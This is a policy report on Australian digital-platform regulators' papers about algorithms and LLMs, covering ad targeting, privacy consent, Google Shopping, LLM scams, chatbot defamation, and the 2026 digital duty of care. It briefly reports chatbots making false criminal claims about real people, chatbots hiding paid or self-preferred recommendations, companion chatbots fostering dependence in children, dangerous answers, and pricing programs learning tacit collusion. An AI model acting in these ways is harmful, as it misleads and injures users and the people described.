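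Facebook doesn't report the race of the people an advertisement reaches, so Ali and colleagues used American voter records, which in some states list race. They uploaded lists of Black voters from one set of regions and white voters from another, then inferred race from the locations that Facebook did report. This method wouldn't work in Australia, where the electoral roll doesn't record race. Australian researchers have instead asked volunteers to install software that collects the advertisements they see. This produces real examples, but volunteers may not be typical users, and the software can't show who else saw an advertisement.

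### Data collection and consent

Platforms profit from detailed profiles and often cannot tell in advance which facts will be useful, so they collect a wide range of data. The people the data describes bear most of the risk that it will be leaked or misused.

DP-REG cites the OAIC's 2020 *Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey*, in which more than half of respondents were uncomfortable with online businesses keeping records of what they had said and done online, and 81% considered it misuse for an organisation to ask for information that didn't seem relevant to the transaction. In the 2023 edition, 84% wanted more control over how organisations collect and use their information, and only 32% felt in control of their privacy. The 2020 and 2023 figures come from different questions, so they do not show whether attitudes changed.

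People can in principle refuse to share their information, but they usually agree to long terms that they may not understand, often to get a service they need. Even someone who reads the terms carefully could not predict which companies will receive their information through bid requests in an advertising auction. Surveys measure discomfort rather than harm, but they suggest that people who click "agree" are not happy with the terms.

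One person's consent can also expose other people's data. In the Cambridge Analytica affair, a personality quiz on Facebook collected data about the friends of people who installed it. According to the OAIC, 53 people in Australia installed the app, putting the information of about 311,000 Australian users at risk. In December 2024, Meta agreed to a A$50 million payment programme to settle the regulator's case.

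### Self-preferencing

Rankings can also harm a platform's competitors. DP-REG's main example is the Google Shopping case, in which the European Commission found that Google had abused its dominance in search to favour its own price comparison service.

Google placed its own comparison service at or near the top of its search results. It also used algorithms that pushed rival comparison sites down the results, but did not apply them to its own service. In its 2017 decision, the Commission found that even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average only on the fourth page. The first page received about 95% of all clicks. Traffic to some rivals fell by 85% in Britain and by up to 92% in Germany.

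Poor service could also have caused those falls, so the Commission looked at tests that changed the order of results. It found that moving the top result to third place cut its clicks by about half. Google argued that it had improved its results and faced strong competition from Amazon. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion, and the EU's highest court dismissed the company's final appeal in September 2024.

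Unlike Trivago's conduct, Google's self-preferencing could do harm without anyone believing a false claim. A shopper might have been content with the product Google showed while other sites lost the visitors they needed to survive. A law against misleading consumers may therefore not cover self-preferencing.

DP-REG expects LLMs to make it harder to detect when a platform favours its own products. Investigators could find Google's rivals on page four of the search results and count the clicks they had lost. A chatbot that recommends a single product leaves no ranked list to check, and the user may not know whether the chatbot's owner sells the product or was paid to mention it.

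### Fraud and false statements by chatbots

In the second paper, DP-REG describes how LLMs can improve almost every stage of a scam. They correct the grammatical mistakes that used to give fraudulent emails away, imitate a bank's style, and tailor a message to what the victim has posted online. They can also keep up a conversation with the victim, which scammers previously had to do themselves once a simple bot had found a likely target. The same abilities make fake reviews cheaper to produce and harder to recognise.

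The paper relies mostly on commentary about what criminals could do, but a later experiment supports its warning about targeted emails. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding and colleagues sent emails to 101 people. Emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself persuaded 54% of recipients to click on a link, the same share as emails by human experts. The figure for ordinary phishing emails was 12%. The sample was small and the experiment measured clicks rather than financial losses, but matching an expert at a fraction of the cost gives criminals a serious advantage.

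LLMs can also damage someone's reputation when no criminal is involved. ChatGPT falsely described Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Victoria, as guilty in a bribery scandal. Hood considered suing OpenAI for defamation but did not go ahead. By late 2024, ChatGPT stopped mid-response when asked to produce his name, as Ars Technica reported in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt*. This kept it from repeating the false claim, but also from making true statements about him or anyone else called Brian Hood.

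The second paper also mentions an American man who sued OpenAI after a journalist received a ChatGPT response that said the man was being sued for embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the claim.

Correcting an LLM is difficult because its developers usually train it on text scraped from public websites, without asking the people the text describes. A fact learned in training has no single entry to delete, as it would in a database. Some developers let users ask for access, correction or deletion, but people first have to know that a company holds their information. In September 2024 a Meta executive told an Australian Senate committee that the company had trained its AI on adults' public posts and photographs going back to 2007. Meta offered Europeans a way to opt out, but not Australians.

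People also disclose personal information in their prompts. Someone who asks a chatbot about an illness may not realise that the company keeps the conversation, which a data breach could expose.

### Big technology firms' advantages in LLMs

DP-REG thought that LLMs would probably favour companies that were already large. These companies have data from their existing services, while Reddit, X and others have been closing off data that newcomers might have used. They also own the computing power, so a start-up may have to rent it from Microsoft, Google or Amazon while competing with that company's own models. Large companies also have the money to take on legal risks, as when Microsoft promised to pay for its Copilot customers' defence against copyright claims.

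According to the paper, the advantage of having more data is limited, because beyond a certain size, more data brings smaller improvements for the money. Computing power and capital are harder obstacles. OpenAI and Anthropic became serious competitors, but with large investments from the same technology companies.

A dominant company can also promote a product through tying, which means requiring people to take it to get another product they need. For instance, a company could make its LLM work only in its own browser. The ACCC brought a related case against Microsoft in October 2025, after the company added Copilot to its Microsoft 365 subscriptions and raised the price of the annual personal plan from A$109 to A$159. The ACCC alleged that Microsoft hid a cheaper plan without Copilot from about 2.7 million Australians. It sued under consumer law, so the case concerns what Microsoft told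 its customers, not whether competition law allowed it to bundle the products.

### Have LLMs weakened Google's hold on search?

When Microsoft added an LLM to its search engine Bing in February 2023, downloads of the Bing app rose tenfold and commentators predicted that Bing would threaten Google. DP-REG wrote that the threat "may have been overstated". Google already showed direct answers above its links, and large platforms tend to buy or copy new technology. Neeva, a small search engine that gave AI answers with citations, announced its closure in May 2023.

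The Australian figures supported that view at first. In its September 2024 report on search for the Digital Platform Services Inquiry, the ACCC put Google's share of general search at about 94% in August 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT's release. Google added AI summaries to its Australian search results that October, as DP-REG had expected.

Google's position in search rested on agreements with phone companies as well as on quality. In August 2025 it admitted to agreements under which Telstra and Optus, Australia's two largest phone companies, had installed only its search engine on the Android phones they sold between 2019 and 2021. Google agreed to pay a A$55 million penalty.

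However, Google's 94% share of searches on search engines doesn't include the questions people now ask a chatbot instead, so Google could keep that share while search engines became less important. An American judge took this possibility seriously in September 2025, when he cited competition from AI companies among his reasons for not making Google sell its Chrome browser. DP-REG was right that Bing would not quickly displace Google, but it gave less attention to the chance that people would stop using search engines for some questions.

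## Which gaps in their powers did the regulators identify, and which have been closed?

The two working papers contain little about gaps in the regulators' powers. The gaps appear in the joint submission that the four agency heads signed and sent to the government's "Safe and responsible AI in Australia" consultation in July 2023.

| Regulator | Gap in July 2023 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| ACCC | No specific law on scams over digital platforms | Scams Prevention Framework Act, February 2025 |
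| ACCC | No general ban on unfair trading | Government announced a ban, October 2024 |
| ACCC | No competition codes for particular platform services | Government proposed a new regime, December 2024 |
| ACMA | Misinformation code is voluntary | Government withdrew its bill, November 2024 |
| OAIC | Privacy Act review proposals not yet law | First reforms passed in late 2024, more proposed in 2026 |
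| eSafety | Little power to require safe design | Digital duty of care passed, November 2026 |
| All four | Code and technical material held overseas is hard to obtain | Duty of care gives eSafety some new access |

### Existing laws or a new one for AI?

DP-REG wanted the government to strengthen existing laws before considering a separate regime for AI. The main argument, in the OAIC's part of the submission, is that the Privacy Act doesn't mention particular technologies, so it already covered AI when chatbots arrived. Detailed rules for one technology could date quickly or miss organisations that lawmakers meant to cover.

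Others who answered the consultation asked for more. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research non-profit, wanted measures aimed at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. It makes sense to treat these models separately because consumer, privacy and safety laws mostly apply to the business that deals with the public, and the model's developer may be a different company in another country. eSafety gives this view some support in its part of the joint submission, where it concedes that it can usually act only after a product is available to Australians.

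In September 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, with a new AI Act as one option for enforcing them. It dropped that approach in its National AI Plan of December 2025, choosing instead to rely on existing laws, supported by a new AI Safety Institute. The digital duty of care also fits DP-REG's preferred course, because it amends the Online Safety Act and covers AI along with everything else online.

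### Scams and unfair trading

In 2023 a code enforced by ACMA required phone companies to trace and block scam calls and texts. No specific law required social media or messaging services to do the same, so a scammer could avoid the rules by moving the conversation to an app.

The Scams Prevention Framework Act requires businesses to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, but only in industries the minister has designated. The government named banks, phone companies and some digital platforms as the first candidates. The framework offers the regulator a more direct route against those platforms than the ACCC's case against Meta, because the regulator could succeed by showing that a platform had not done enough to stop the scams.

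A ban on unfair trading would cover conduct that harms people without misleading them. For example, a company that lets customers subscribe with one click but makes them phone to cancel may have told them nothing false. Trivago, by contrast, broke existing law because it gave a false impression of its rankings. The ACCC recommended an economy-wide ban in September 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

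The ACCC also wanted an explicit duty on businesses to sell safe products and a clearer statement of how consumer law applies to digital products. In DP-REG's example, a smart home system becomes unsafe after a software update, and it is hard to say who is liable.

### Competition and algorithmic collusion

Ordinary competition law works slowly. In the Google Shopping case, seven years passed between the decision and the end of the appeals. The ACCC therefore recommended codes that would set rules in advance for the most powerful platforms, covering conduct such as self-preferencing and tying. The government's December 2024 proposal takes the same approach.

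Algorithmic collusion is a harder problem because DP-REG thought some forms of it were probably legal. Sellers who agree to fix prices break the law whether or not they use software. But pricing programs may learn to keep prices high without any agreement between sellers.

In an invented example, two petrol stations use separate programs to set their prices each day. Each station makes A$1,000 a day if both charge a high price and A$600 if both charge a low one. A station that undercuts its rival makes A$1,400 that day, but the rival then matches the low price for the rest of the week.

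| Strategy over seven days | First day | Other six days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the price high | A$1,000 | A$6,000 | A$7,000 |
| Undercut on the first day | A$1,400 | A$3,600 | A$5,000 |

A program that learns from experience will learn that undercutting is unprofitable. Drivers then pay the high price, just as they would under a cartel, even though the owners have never communicated. Australia's cartel rules apply only if there is a contract, arrangement or understanding. A wider ban on "concerted practices" still applies only if there is some cooperation between the firms. A law that banned high parallel prices would also catch innocent sellers, since competitors often react to each other's prices.

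### Misinformation

ACMA had the weakest powers for the harm it was most concerned about, misinformation. DIGI, an industry association, manages the voluntary misinformation code. DP-REG thought the code might help show how signatories use recommender systems to deal with misinformation, and noted that the government was consulting on new powers.

The resulting bill would have let ACMA demand information from platforms and, if the industry's own efforts failed, impose enforceable standards. Critics said it would lead platforms to remove lawful speech. The government withdrew the bill in November 2024 because it lacked a Senate majority. The Greens, whose votes later passed the digital duty of care, were among the parties that refused to support the bill.

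The duty of care doesn't obviously fill this gap. The Australian Government's September 2026 draft, the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), lists harmful material ranging from child abuse and terrorism to encouragement of illicit drug use, but not misinformation as such. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) criticised this omission in a commentary, arguing that the duty was unlikely to cover risks to elections and democracy, which are central to the European Union's Digital Services Act.

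### Privacy

The Privacy Act already applied to AI, so the gaps in the OAIC's powers concerned what the Act required and whom it covered. The Act generally exempts businesses with an annual turnover of A$3 million or less. Large platforms earn far more than that, but a small company that builds an app on someone else's LLM may be exempt. The 2024 reforms left the threshold in place.

DP-REG pointed to three proposals that would affect algorithms. The first would require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in significant automated decisions. The second would let people ask how such a decision was made, and the third would let them opt out of targeted advertising. The 2024 reforms adopted only the first, which takes effect on 10 December 2026.

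That disclosure will probably reveal little about social media feeds, because it covers decisions that could significantly affect a person's rights or interests, such as refusing a loan, and one post's place in a feed would rarely qualify. Even where the rule applies, a privacy policy lists the kinds of decision a company makes and doesn't explain why it refused a particular customer.

Further changes were under discussion in September 2026. The law firm Lander & Rogers described government proposals that include a "fair and reasonable" test for handling personal information, along with a draft privacy code for children's online services. The fairness test would matter more than another disclosure rule because a company could fail it even if the user had clicked "agree". It would address the weakness of consent that the first paper describes.

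### eSafety's powers before the duty of care

eSafety had more tools than the other regulators but could seldom use them to change a product's design. Its complaints schemes already covered AI-generated abuse, including sexual deepfakes, and it could order the removal of such material. By July 2023 it had also issued 13 notices requiring companies to report on how they met the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations, each with questions about AI tools for detecting illegal material. Companies had to answer, but if they fell short of the expectations themselves, eSafety could only publish a statement to that effect.

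Industry codes were enforceable but could fall behind the technology. In 2023 eSafety sent the draft code for search engines back to the industry because it didn't deal with generative AI features, and registered a new version that September.

The biggest gap was in oversight before a product's release. eSafety's Safety by Design programme encourages companies to assess risks while they are developing a product, but it is voluntary. In the submission, the regulators asked the government to consider oversight during development. They also referred to the upcoming independent review of the Online Safety Act. According to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026), that review found that the framework had not kept pace with changes online.

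### The digital duty of care

Parliament passed the duty of care on 25 November 2026. The vote was 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives and 36 to 23 in the Senate, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The law requires online services to look for foreseeable harms and reduce them. Previously, eSafety mostly responded to harmful material after it appeared. The duty will replace the industry codes and the non-binding expectations, according to the law firm Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026).

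Under the September draft, which Parliament later amended, the duty requires a provider to ensure a safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable". This means weighing the likelihood and severity of a harm against the cost of reducing it and the effect on users' privacy. The provider must assess risks in writing, including those from the design of its service, at least once a year and before any change that could create new risks.

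These assessments partly close the gap that eSafety described in 2023. A platform that wants to add a chatbot would have to consider the risks before launching it. But the draft doesn't require eSafety's approval. It also applies to existing service providers, so it is less clear what a new company must do before its first release.

**Recommender systems.** Social media platforms must offer an easy-to-find switch that turns off algorithmic feeds, according to Stan (2026) in *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*. They must also assess the risks of addictive features such as endless scrolling.

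The draft defines a recommender feature as one that selects material using any information associated with a user's account and displays it. Read literally, this definition includes a time-ordered feed of posts from accounts the user follows, since the platform stores the list of followed accounts with the user's account. The effect of the switch will depend on what platforms may show instead of the usual feed.

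The experiments on feeds suggest that letting adults turn off the ranking would have only modest benefits, since turning it off did little to change users' political attitudes. The option would also help only those who used it.

The draft is much stricter for children. Social media services would have to turn off recommender features, endless feeds and popularity counts for under-16s, again as far as reasonably practicable. Because the draft treats these features as having "negative behavioural impacts", eSafety would not have to prove that a particular feed had harmed anyone. That would be difficult to prove with the existing evidence about teenagers.

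In May 2026 the Australian Government's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* confirmed that the duty would apply to many generative AI services, including chatbots. The lower house then accepted an amendment from the independent MP Kate Chaney. According to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*, it requires services to protect children from chatbots designed to simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships. Children may still use other chatbots.

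The draft also covers more ordinary failures. Its lists of harmful material include encouragement of self-harm, disordered eating and illicit drug use. Researchers got dangerous answers from ChatGPT on similar subjects in 2025. Under the draft, a chatbot company would have to look for such answers itself instead of waiting for a complaint.

The duty takes effect about a year after passage, in late 2027. Some takedown powers in the draft start sooner, on the day after royal assent. They let eSafety give app stores and search engines 24 hours to remove "nudify" apps, which generate fake nude images of real people.

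The draft set the maximum penalty for breaching the duty at 60,000 penalty units, or A$21.84 million at A$364 a unit. A court can fine a company up to five times that amount, about A$109 million. In return for their votes, the Greens got the maximum raised to 5% of global revenue, which is more than A$109 million for any company with revenue above about A$2.2 billion. A company with revenue of A$300 billion could be fined up to A$15 billion. The communications minister, Anika Wells, pointed out that European courts tend to impose only part of the maximum.

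The Greens also won a right for individuals and groups to sue platforms that breach the duty, so enforcement will not depend entirely on eSafety's budget or priorities.

### Objections to the duty of care

The conservative opposition argues that the law will lead to censorship, and its leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal it if he wins the 2028 election. The US ambassador, David Brat, warned that vaguely defined harms and large fines would together push platforms to remove lawful speech.

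A platform risks a fine if it leaves up a harmful post, but usually risks only annoying a user if it removes a harmless one. It can respond by lowering the threshold at which its software removes posts, which would also take down more harmless ones.

Sarah Henderson, the opposition's communications spokesperson, called the harms "undefined", according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). That is too strong, because the draft gives detailed lists. The bill that the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee examined also had exclusions for public health, public interest and religious material, according to the contents of the committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026).

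Critics have a stronger case against the power to extend the lists. Under the draft, the minister could add any material that "may cause serious harm" without a new Act. In *Coalition opposes Labor's digital duty of care bill*, the Liberal Party of Australia objected to giving the minister so much power. The minister could in principle use this power to add misinformation, which some of the law's critics fear and others want.

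Johnson and Ambrose (2026) raised different concerns in *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. They argued that broad definitions make compliance difficult, that the enforcement powers threaten encryption and that private lawsuits would often be frivolous. The draft partly addresses the encryption concern by exempting lawful private communications between consenting adults. But a service that cannot read its users' messages cannot tell which are lawful or whether the sender is an adult.

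### Access to code held overseas

All four regulators had difficulty obtaining algorithms, code and other technical material that companies may store overseas. DP-REG expected this difficulty to become more common as the use of AI grew. It also warned that people could use generative AI to flood public consultations with unique submissions, leaving staff unable to pick out the genuine ones, a problem that had received much less attention.

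The duty of care would help eSafety with part of the access problem. Under the draft bill, a company must keep each risk assessment for at least six years and hand it over within 30 days of a request. The bill also provides for transparency reports, a scheme to give approved researchers access to data, and the use of "sock puppet" identities. These test accounts show what a feed recommends to, say, a 14-year-old girl, without relying on the company's description.

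None of this gives the regulators a right to inspect ranking code, and the risk assessments go to eSafety, not to the ACCC, ACMA or the OAIC. Those agencies still depend largely on their existing investigative powers and on the courts, which can be slow, as in the ACCC's case against Meta.

### How much influence did the papers have?

Most of the reforms had begun before the papers appeared. The ACCC recommended scam rules, an unfair trading ban and competition codes in September 2022. The Privacy Act review had already made its proposals when the regulators wrote their submission, and the government had announced the review of the Online Safety Act. The regulators were pointing to work already under way, so the later laws are poor evidence that anyone acted on their advice. The government's decision to rely on existing laws for AI matches DP-REG's position, but it is also poor evidence of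 this because it came more than two years later, after the government had considered the alternative.

The papers' documented influence is mostly on the regulators themselves. The ACCC used them in its Digital Platform Services Inquiry, where it also recommended that the government make DP-REG permanent. In June 2026 a memorandum of understanding set out the forum's joint work. Such a memorandum can settle how agencies share information and divide their work, but only Parliament can give them the powers they lacked in 2023.
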